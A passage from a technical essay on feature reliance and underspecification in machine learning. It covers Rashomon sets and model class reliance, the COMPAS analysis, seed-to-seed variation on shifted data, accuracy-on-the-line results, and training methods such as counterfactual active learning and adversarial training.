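Influence counts any change in the output, whether it makes the output better or worse. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead measures the effect on the loss. It defines *model reliance* as the expected loss after the feature is randomly redrawn, divided by the expected loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the expected loss doubles.

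The ratio is undefined when the loss is zero, so we assume 10 per cent of applicants in each group go against the pattern: some young applicants with low incomes repay, and some older applicants with high incomes default. All four predictors then have a risk of 0.1. If we redraw income, the income predictor is wrong half of the time, so its reliance on income is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The age predictor's error stays at 0.1, so its reliance on income is 1. AND and OR each have an error of 0.3 after the redraw, so their reliance is 3.

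The calculation changes each applicant's income but keeps their original label, so a young person who defaulted still counts as a default after being assigned a high income. Young people who actually have high incomes may well repay, and then the income predictor would be right about them. So a reliance of 5 on income does not mean the predictor would do badly in a population where age and income are unrelated.

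Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which avoids impossible inputs by exchanging a feature's values only between people who match on all other features. In the lender's data, applicants of the same age all have the same income, so the exchange changes nothing and the conditional reliance is 1 for both features in all four predictors. On-manifold Shapley values divided the credit equally in this example, so two methods that use only realistic inputs can give different results.

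Another common method trains a second predictor without the feature and compares the losses. Training without income would return the age predictor, and training without age would return the income predictor. The risk is the same either way, so by this method neither feature matters, although a predictor that ignores both can do no better than guessing. Fisher and colleagues note that this comparison involves two predictors, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

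They mainly propose measuring reliance in every accurate predictor instead of one. The *near-optimal set* consists of all predictors in a class whose risk is within a chosen margin of a reference predictor's. It is also called the *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set. In the noisy version of the lender's example, the near-optimal set contains the same four predictors for any margin below 0.4, and the range is 1 to 5 for both income and age.

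If the upper end of the range is low, no accurate predictor in the class relies much on the feature, so the lender could drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every accurate predictor in the class relies on it heavily. If the range is wide, as in the example, accuracy does not determine how much a predictor in the class relies on the feature.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the tool, so they studied models that imitate its scores for violent reoffending. Their data covered 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They used 500 records to choose the model class and the reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The margin was 10 per cent of the cross-validated loss.

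| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range in the near-optimal set | 95 per cent interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Redrawing race and sex increased the reference model's loss by 9 per cent. But for other models that imitate the scores about as well, the increase is as high as 56 per cent, and at least one hardly relies on race and sex at all. All of them rely substantially on age, prior offences and the type of charge. The range of reliance on these three features does not overlap with the range for race and sex, although the 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly.

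To draw a conclusion about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that their class contains a model that imitates COMPAS accurately and relies on race and sex to the same degree, including through unmeasured proxies. Under that assumption, race and sex play no role in the scores or at most a modest one. Fisher and colleagues add that prior offences can partly act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than behaviour. Even if the scores rely little on a defendant's recorded race, they may still depend on race through prior offences.

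The choice of class also affects the range. The figure of 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, accurate or not, because a limit on the size of the models' coefficients rules out higher values. Without such a limit, reliance can grow indefinitely at no cost in accuracy. In the earlier example of two identical features, every linear predictor with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. If the features have mean 0 and variance 1, redrawing the first raises the expected squared error from zero to

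(1 − w₂)² + w₁² = 2w₁²

The increase is 0.5 for weights of (1/2, 1/2) and 4.5 for weights of (3/2, −1/2). Larger weights of opposite sign can make it arbitrarily large.

### Finding the near-optimal set

The lender can list 16 predictors by hand, but for larger classes the near-optimal set is hard to find. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave the first complete list of near-optimal models for a complicated non-linear class on real data. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and makes a prediction at each end point, or leaf. With only ten binary features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees.

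The method builds trees piece by piece and scores each one by its training error plus a penalty for every leaf. Suppose the best possible score is 0.30 and the margin is 5 per cent, so a tree qualifies with a score of up to 0.315. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and an unfinished tree has four leaves, of which those already settled misclassify 28 per cent of the records. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, its score would be at least 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32, which is above the limit. The program can therefore discard this tree and every tree that could be built from it.

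On criminal-recidivism data that include COMPAS scores, one setting with a margin of 15 per cent produced about 10¹² near-optimal trees. Some of these trees apply the same tests in a different order and compute the same function, so there are fewer distinct predictors than trees. Sampling methods found very few near-optimal trees. On one small benchmark, the complete search found about 10⁸ in 46 seconds, while a Bayesian sampler found 488 distinct trees in the same time, most of them not near-optimal.

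With the full list, Xin and colleagues could compute model class reliance exactly. In survey data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, the ranges for features recording how often people go to bars had the highest lower and upper ends, so these features mattered most in all the accurate trees. In the recidivism data, features based on prior offences were very important to some accurate trees, but a high upper end does not show that every accurate tree relies on them.

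Separate ranges for each feature can also mislead. In the lender's example, no accurate predictor ignores both features, but a reader might think one does because both ranges start at 1. Dong and Rudin (2020) therefore record each near-optimal predictor's reliance on all the features as a single point in *Variable Importance Clouds*. For income and age, the points are (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3), with AND and OR sharing the last one. These lie on a downward-sloping line, so a predictor can rely less on one feature only by relying more on the other. Dong and Rudin expect this pattern when features are highly correlated.

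A complete list of near-optimal models for one dataset may still change a great deal with a new sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled an artificial dataset of 124 records 500 times. The near-optimal set had ten members for some resamples and over ten thousand for others. They measured a model's reliance on a feature as a difference, so 0 means no reliance. On one resample, reliance on one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that an accurate model can do without it. On another, the range for the same feature was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every accurate model needs it.

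Donnelly and colleagues replace the range with a distribution. For each resample, they find the near-optimal set and calculate the share of its models whose reliance on the feature is at most k. They average these shares over the resamples, so extreme models that are near-optimal on only a few resamples have little effect on the result.

This deals with variation between samples but does not resolve ties. With enough records, nearly every resample of the lender's noisy data leaves the same four predictors. The distribution then assigns probabilities of about 1/4 to a reliance on income near 1, 1/2 to a reliance near 3 and 1/4 to a reliance near 5. These probabilities come from counting the predictors in the class and would be different in another class. To connect the distribution with the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models which closely match that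 process in loss also closely match it in reliance. They argue that this is realistic for several kinds of model, including linear ones. The assumption fails for equivalent predictors, which have identical losses but can have very different reliance.

Faster computers have extended complete searches to other model classes. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, search for all near-optimal linear and logistic regression models that use at most k features. They process many partial solutions at once on a graphics processor, and the search ends with a proof that no qualifying feature set is missing. If too many sets qualify, the search can instead return a fixed number of the best ones.

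Liu and Lodi tried this on 1,000 artificial records with 1,000 features, ten of which determined the probability of each label. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. The features that appeared most often in the 1,000 best models were mostly the true ones, but feature 599 appeared in place of the true feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, and Liu and Lodi conclude that they are nearly interchangeable. The mistake comes from a sample in which a feature and its neighbour predict the labels about equally well, and cannot come from an incomplete search. Since the correlation between neighbours is below 1, more records should eventually distinguish them.

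### Auditing one predictor

An auditor who can submit any input to the lender's predictor and see its output can measure influence directly. With 1,000 independent pairs of original and redrawn applicants, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true influence with 95 per cent probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. The auditor does not need to know who repaid. But an auditor who queries only realistic applicants cannot tell which of the four predictors the lender has, no matter how many queries they make.

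A finding of no influence means only that redrawing the feature does not change the predictor's decisions. The income predictor refuses every young applicant in P, even though age has no influence on it. A feature with low influence can also have a large effect on a few people. If a feature affects decisions only for a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants, its influence cannot exceed 0.01, even if every redraw changes the decision for that group.

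The result also applies only to the predictor the auditor examined. If the lender retrains it, the new version may have the same accuracy but rely on the features to different degrees, so it needs its own audit.

Auditing a single predictor can sometimes support a conclusion about the task. If an accurate predictor ignores age, the lender does not need age to reach that accuracy on P. But if an accurate predictor uses age, another may do equally well without it. To establish that age is necessary, an auditor would have to show that every accurate predictor in the class relies on it, and even then a larger class might contain one that does not.

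The auditor also cannot tell from influence alone whether the predictor uses the right feature, because the right feature depends on how often young people with high incomes repay.

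## How much equally accurate models differ on new data

The lender's four tied predictors come from an artificial example, so they don't show how much equally accurate networks differ in practice. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times and found that copies that were similarly accurate on P sometimes differed widely on unusual data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared thousands of different models and found that accuracy on P often predicts accuracy on shifted data almost exactly.

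### Retraining the same model

D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model after changing something arbitrary in the training pipeline, usually the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They check that the resulting predictors have nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from P, and then apply stress tests. Some tests score the predictor separately on different groups within the test data. Others use data that differ from P in a known way. Still others edit an input in a way that should not change the output, and check whether it does.

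Underspecification, unlike harder data or a structural conflict, can make copies of a model differ, so D'Amour and colleagues look for a spread in their performance on new data. This spread should be large compared with that on the training distribution P, hard to predict from held-out accuracy, and too systematic to be chance.

Changing the seed produces only some of the near-optimal predictors. A different optimiser or input encoding might produce predictors that no seed would, so the measured spread probably understates the full range. A narrow spread does not prove that the data determine the answer, because all the copies may share an inductive bias that selects the same predictor from many that fit.

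### Photographs and medical records

In the largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. The stress tests included artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

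| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelated images produced the widest spread for ResNet-50. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of copies score between 15 and 24.5 per cent on them. Chance differences on individual images cannot explain this spread. The test has 50,000 images, so if each copy's errors were independent from one image to the next, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most 0.18 points. The spread was much smaller on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet.

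The ObjectNet spread was nevertheless larger than chance would produce. D'Amour and colleagues calculated that if errors fell at random among the copies, a spread that large would have a probability of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and less than 0.001 for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet images, the corresponding probabilities were 0.20 and 0.47, so those small differences in accuracy could easily be chance.

Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of ImageNet images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images. For BiT, disagreement rose from 6 to 25 per cent. Most of this increase accompanies a rise in the error rate, since networks that are wrong more often have more chances to give different wrong answers. For ResNet-50, the ratio of the disagreement rate to the error rate is about 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet. The pixelation result is therefore stronger evidence than disagreement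 that the copies have learned to use different features. The 16 per cent disagreement on ImageNet also shows that the ResNet-50 copies are not equivalent on P, even though their risk is nearly equal.

The medical results are similar but rest on fewer models. Ten networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. Their accuracy varied more on images from a fifth type, absent from training, than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one, but D'Amour and colleagues still found a larger spread after allowing for the difference in size (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also differed in how well their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease, but only on images from the new camera.

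The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten networks that classified skin conditions. The networks differed more in their accuracy on patients with the same skin type than in their overall accuracy. For three of the four skin types tested, the extra variation was consistent with sampling noise, with p-values of 0.54, 0.42 and 0.29. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, but four independent tests with no real effect would produce at least one p-value this low about 11 per cent of the time. Miller and colleagues point out that the analysis did not correct for multiple tests, although D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

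D'Amour and colleagues tested feature reliance more directly with hospital records. They trained fifteen networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using five seeds for each of three designs. The networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on P, on a scale where higher is better. The researchers then changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, because staff usually order standard tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring. After these changes, the scores fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients and times.

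Among the 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure, accuracy on British test subjects only weakly predicted accuracy on non-British ones. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order in both populations. The usual method of choosing among correlated variants gave slightly more accurate scores than random choices did for British subjects, but no more accurate scores for non-British subjects.

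### How much variation is noise?

Copies of a model can have different test scores even if their risks are equal, because each makes mistakes on slightly different examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, developed a way to separate this noise from real differences in risk.

In one experiment, a researcher trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images. But when he split those images in half, the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Choosing the seed with the best test score would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images from the same distribution.

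The correction uses the share of runs that misclassify each image, ε_i. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error between runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Any variance above what independent errors would give is evidence that some runs really are better than others. For CIFAR-10, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.03 points, for the real differences between runs.

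For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a simpler rule. If real differences between runs are negligible, the standard deviation of the test error is approximately √(error/(2n)). The rule assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among applicants for whom 30 per cent of runs predict repayment, for example, 30 per cent repay. A lender with an error rate of 10 per cent and 2,000 test records should expect the test error of retrained predictors to have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, even if they all have the same risk.

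Distribution shift makes the real differences between models larger. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated that the real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images. It was 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that imitates the original, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. Among 50 runs, the best and worst would differ on average by more than a point on the sketches. This supports the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues with a much larger sample, but the effect is modest for this kind of shift, and Jordan does not explain its cause.

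Models trained the same way can also differ in accuracy on P. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation of accuracy on P was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. A wide spread on new data would be much weaker evidence of underspecification for the larger model, because some of its runs were already clearly worse on P.

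### Sentences that defeat a shortcut

The widest differences between seeds appear on tests that target a particular shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, using MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from many kinds of text. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

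On held-out MNLI data, accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test built around shortcuts that work on much of MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for "She turned back to him", which does imply "She turned to him", but fails when word order matters, since a doctor may visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor.

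The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50.

| Type of sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The first four rows are strong evidence of underspecification. In the last row, however, every run failed. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly all of them concluded that the student stopped the doctor. Results were also fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories. All runs did well in three of these, where the shortcuts give the right answer, and badly in the other two, where the shortcuts fail. Retraining with a new seed would not help with these failures. They may come from a structural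 conflict in the training data or from an inductive bias that all the runs share, but the experiment does not show which.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima which training is equally likely to reach. Later work supports a version of this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs which did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lie in different basins from runs which failed. Basins are regions of weight space with low loss, separated by regions of higher loss. The seed may therefore determine which of a few broad strategies a run learns, although scores also vary among runs with the same strategy.

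D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with the larger BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each 20 times. All 100 predictors scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on one MNLI test set, and this accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS. Its correlations with accuracy on sentences with spelling mistakes were somewhat higher, at 0.40 and 0.43. Scores on different stress tests were usually only weakly related, so the run with the best HANS score would not reliably handle negation or numbers well.

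The same method produced 100 predictors for each of two tasks in which a model might use gender stereotypes. In one task, the predictor rated how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much more similar it rated "a woman is walking" than "a man is walking" to a sentence about a doctor, a nurse or another professional, and correlated this difference with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between predictors. In the other task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so the seed mattered about as much as the type of model.

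Accuracy on the pronoun task stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent and was almost unrelated to the gender correlation. A model can evidently be accurate without a strong gender correlation, and the pretraining seed affects how strong that correlation is.

These experiments used models from 2018 and 2019. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined newer designs that generate text, with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were of the largest size, and in both the training loss had jumped suddenly.

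The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 by the end of training. If answers are spread evenly over four options, two runs would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent.

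Measures of gender bias also varied between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks, some with few or poorly written questions. Unreliable benchmarks may also explain part of the earlier variation in stereotypes. They are a less convincing explanation for HANS, where the differences are too large to be sampling noise and follow identifiable sentence types. The 2025 results do not show how much seeds matter in much larger models, which are very expensive to pretrain repeatedly.

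### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether models that are more accurate on P are also more accurate on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and varied the architecture, settings, training time and amount of data. For each model they plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on P.

They rescaled both axes with the *probit* transformation, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy of 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2. This gives more weight to differences near 100 per cent. On these axes, many of the plots were very nearly straight lines. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

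| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recreated test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | Recreated test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
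| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Longer training or more data from P moved a model along the same line. Someone choosing a model for next year's satellite images could therefore choose the one most accurate on this year's.

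The domain-adaptation bounds described earlier do not predict this pattern. When the distance between two populations is large, they allow almost any accuracy on the new one. Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple model instead. Let the label y be −1 or 1, and let the input be normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear predictor with weights w then has accuracy

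acc_P = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖))

In the new population Q, the mean becomes aμ + bΔ and the standard deviation becomes cσ, where Δ is a randomly chosen direction of length 1. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (b/(cσ)) · (w·Δ)/‖w‖

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on how closely the weights align with the random direction. In d dimensions this alignment is typically about 1/√d, so the term is small when d is large, for any predictor chosen without knowledge of Δ.

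Miller and colleagues simulate this with a = 0.7, b = 0.5, c = 1, σ = 0.032 and d = 100,000. With these values, a predictor that is 95 per cent accurate on P should be about 87.5 per cent accurate on Q. Their theorem implies that its accuracy on Q is between 84.5 and 90.1 per cent, with 95 per cent probability.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues report several exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. The new images come from a hospital not in the training data and differ mainly in staining and imaging methods. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on P had accuracies from about 50 to 95 per cent at the new hospital. Neither averaging ten training runs for each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced it considerably.

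Random noise can also weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and their accuracy on the altered ones. Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and found an R² of only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images.

Adding equally strong noise to every feature can separate predictors that have the same accuracy on P, because the noise obscures small-scale features more. Suppose feature A has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1, while feature B has a mean of 0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A predictor that uses either feature alone is right 84.1 per cent of the time. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both features, the predictor that uses A is still right 83.1 per cent of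 the time, but the one that uses B falls to 62.4 per cent. If the noise is instead proportional to each feature's standard deviation, both predictors lose the same amount of accuracy.

Pretraining can also move a model off the line, since the extra data may contain information about the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch on the wildlife images, but the same line on the satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

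Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to particular shifts, such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its first recreated test set. For these shifts, they conjecture that the accuracy on P of models trained by ERM on P predicts their accuracy on the shifted data to within 1 percentage point. They state that not all shifts show linear trends.

### How both results can hold

Models with equal accuracy on P can differ on new data even if, across models of very different accuracy, accuracy on new data closely follows a line against accuracy on P. An R² of 0.995 leaves 0.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the typical distance from the line is √0.005, or about 7 per cent, of the standard deviation across all the models. If that standard deviation is 0.5 on the probit scale, the typical distance is 0.035, or about 1.1 percentage points for a model with 75 per cent accuracy. Scatter of this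 size could hide any trend among copies whose accuracy on P differs by only 0.1 points.

BiT is about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet, while the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points or less. Accuracy on P is therefore a safe guide for choosing between the two networks, but it helps little in choosing among the 50 copies of ResNet-50. Miller and colleagues argue similarly, in reply to D'Amour and colleagues, that ObjectNet accuracy may vary more than ImageNet accuracy but is still predictable across models.

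How much equally accurate models differ on new data depends on the kind of shift as well as on which models are compared. Each point in the plots of Miller and colleagues is a single trained model, so differences between seeds add to the scatter around the line. If the points lie close to the line, those differences must be small for that shift. This agrees with the seed variation of 0.071 points that Jordan found on ImageNet-V2. On HANS, by contrast, runs with practically the same accuracy on P differed by up to 50 points in the word-overlap category.

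A small example shows how one shift can produce a line, a spread or a reversal. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut both equal the label, 1 or −1, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A predictor gives them weights w_C and w_S. Its accuracy on P is

Φ((w_C + w_S) / √(w_C² + w_S²))

In a new population, the shortcut points to the opposite label, so w_S changes sign in the numerator.

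| Core weight : shortcut weight | Accuracy on P | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 : 1 | 89.7% | 73.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 : 3 | 89.7% | 26.4% |
| 0 : 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

The second and fourth predictors have the same accuracy on P but differ by 47 points after the shift, as in the experiments with seeds. From the first row to the third, accuracy on P rises while accuracy after the shift falls, so comparing only those three predictors would show a negative trend.

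Now suppose every model weights the two features 3 to 1, but the weaker models also give some weight to features that contain only noise. The noise reduces both probit accuracies in the same proportion. If it lowers a model's accuracy on P to 73.6 per cent, the model's accuracy after the shift is 62.4 per cent. The probit accuracies of all such models lie on a straight line with slope ½, even though the shortcut has reversed.

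Real collections of models probably mix these kinds of variation. Better training usually reduces the effect of noise, which creates a positive trend. Differences in how much models rely on the shortcut scatter models around this trend and, if large enough, can reverse it. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) find that mislabelled examples and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

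### Do the benchmarks test spurious features?

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark may be a poor test of shortcuts if accuracy on P and accuracy on the new data are strongly positively correlated across models. If a shift makes a shortcut harmful, models that rely on the shortcut should be more accurate on P and less accurate on the new data. A strong positive correlation therefore suggests that the benchmark contains no such shift.

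The two-feature example supports part of this argument. If the shortcut keeps 80 per cent of its strength instead of reversing, accuracy after the shift is 84.1 per cent for the predictor that ignores the shortcut, 88.5 per cent for the 3 : 1 predictor and 89.8 per cent for the 1 : 1 predictor. The predictors rank in the same order as on P, so using the shortcut raises the benchmark score. A researcher who removed the shortcut from a model would see its score fall and might conclude that the method had failed, although the model would do much better in a population where the shortcut reverses.

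But a tight line does not prove that the shortcut stayed useful. The models that all weight the features 3 to 1 lie exactly on a line even though the shortcut has reversed. The inference therefore holds only if the tested models differ enough in how much they rely on the shortcut, and models trained by ERM on the same data may not. Researchers could check this by adding models known to rely on the shortcut to different degrees, such as one trained on data in which the shortcut is uninformative, and seeing whether they fall off the line.

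Benchmarks with a tight line can be useful even if they don't test shortcuts. Someone who classifies satellite images wants to know how well a model will do on next year's images, whatever features it uses, and the satellite benchmark is good evidence of that. It gives much less reason to trust the same model in a setting where the correlation behind a useful shortcut might reverse.

HANS consists of sentences chosen to defeat particular shortcuts, so a low score shows that a model relies on one but not how often that would cause mistakes in ordinary use. A model that fails every swapped-subject sentence could still work well on text where such pairs are rare. Estimating the harm requires knowing how common they are in the intended setting, which neither MNLI accuracy nor the HANS score measures.

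## Training methods that separate otherwise equivalent predictors

To get the income predictor instead of the age predictor, the lender has to give the training program information beyond records from P, such as labels for unusual applicants or a rule that predictions should not depend on age. Adding more records from P or comparing test scores will not help.

An objective that depends only on a predictor's outputs on the training distribution P gives equivalent predictors the same score, however it weights the examples. A method can separate them only if it uses their outputs on other inputs. Methods that only change how examples from P are scored can still separate predictors that have almost the same average loss but make their mistakes on different people.

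### Labels on new inputs

Sen and colleagues propose *counterfactual active learning*, in which a program creates unusual inputs and asks for their labels. The method relies on an auditor, who decides which features to investigate, and a labeller, who knows the right output for any input. Each round has five steps:

1. The program trains a predictor on the current data and measures the influence of every feature.
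2. The auditor picks a feature whose influence looks suspicious.
3. The program takes k records and redraws that feature in each, independently of the other features.
4. The labeller gives the right output for each altered record.
5. The program adds the altered records and their labels to the training data and retrains.

The process ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the influences stop changing.

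Suppose repayment follows income but training has returned the age predictor. Age has an influence of 1/2 on this predictor and income has none, so an auditor worried about age discrimination chooses to redraw age. After the redraw, a quarter of the altered applicants are young with high incomes and a quarter are older with low incomes. The label "repay" for a young, high-income applicant rules out the age and AND predictors, and the label "default" for an older, low-income applicant rules out the age and OR predictors. Once the data include one of each, only the income predictor has no training errors. Twenty queries include both with a probability of 99.4 per cent. If repayment really followed age, the same queries would confirm the age predictor.

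Sen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. One contains census records, with 13 features for predicting income. Another comes from a national survey of young people, with 6 features for predicting whether someone has a history of arrests. The third contains loans from the company Lending Club, with 19 features for predicting which loans it would write off.

Sen and colleagues used a model rather than people to label the altered records. They trained this model on a full dataset and treated its outputs as the right answers. They then removed every record that met a randomly chosen condition, which created artificial correlations, and trained a second model on part of what remained. They ran 20 rounds of 200 queries for the second model, or 4,000 labels in total, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

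With logistic regression, the second model's influences moved close to those of the labelling model on all three datasets. Its error on the restricted data did not rise, and its error on the full data fell. When the labelling model instead supplied labels for ordinary records from the restricted data, the second model's influences hardly changed. The two models' influences also converged with decision trees and random forests.

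In the fastest version, the simulated auditor always chose the feature whose influence differed most from its influence in the labelling model. A real auditor would not know that difference. Choosing features at random also worked, but it was slower except on the survey data, which have few features.

The synthetic labeller is a more serious limitation. It labels every record with the same certainty and at the same cost, and its labels for unusual records are a model's extrapolations. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real labeller might need to run experiments. The lender, for example, would have to lend to some young people with high incomes and wait to see who repaid. No experiment could supply a label for some altered records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

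### Assumed invariance

It is cheaper to assume that certain changes to an input never change the right output. *Adversarial training* makes this assumption about small changes. An *adversarial example* is typically an image that someone has altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but that a network now misclassifies. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the highest loss within a distance ε of it:

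minimise over f: E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(X + δ), Y) ]

The perturbation δ contains one number for each pixel value, and ‖δ‖ is its size. For each image, the program searches for a δ that raises the loss by following the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. This training can separate two equivalent predictors if their outputs differ within ε of the inputs that P produces. If they differ only further away, the objective has the same value for both.

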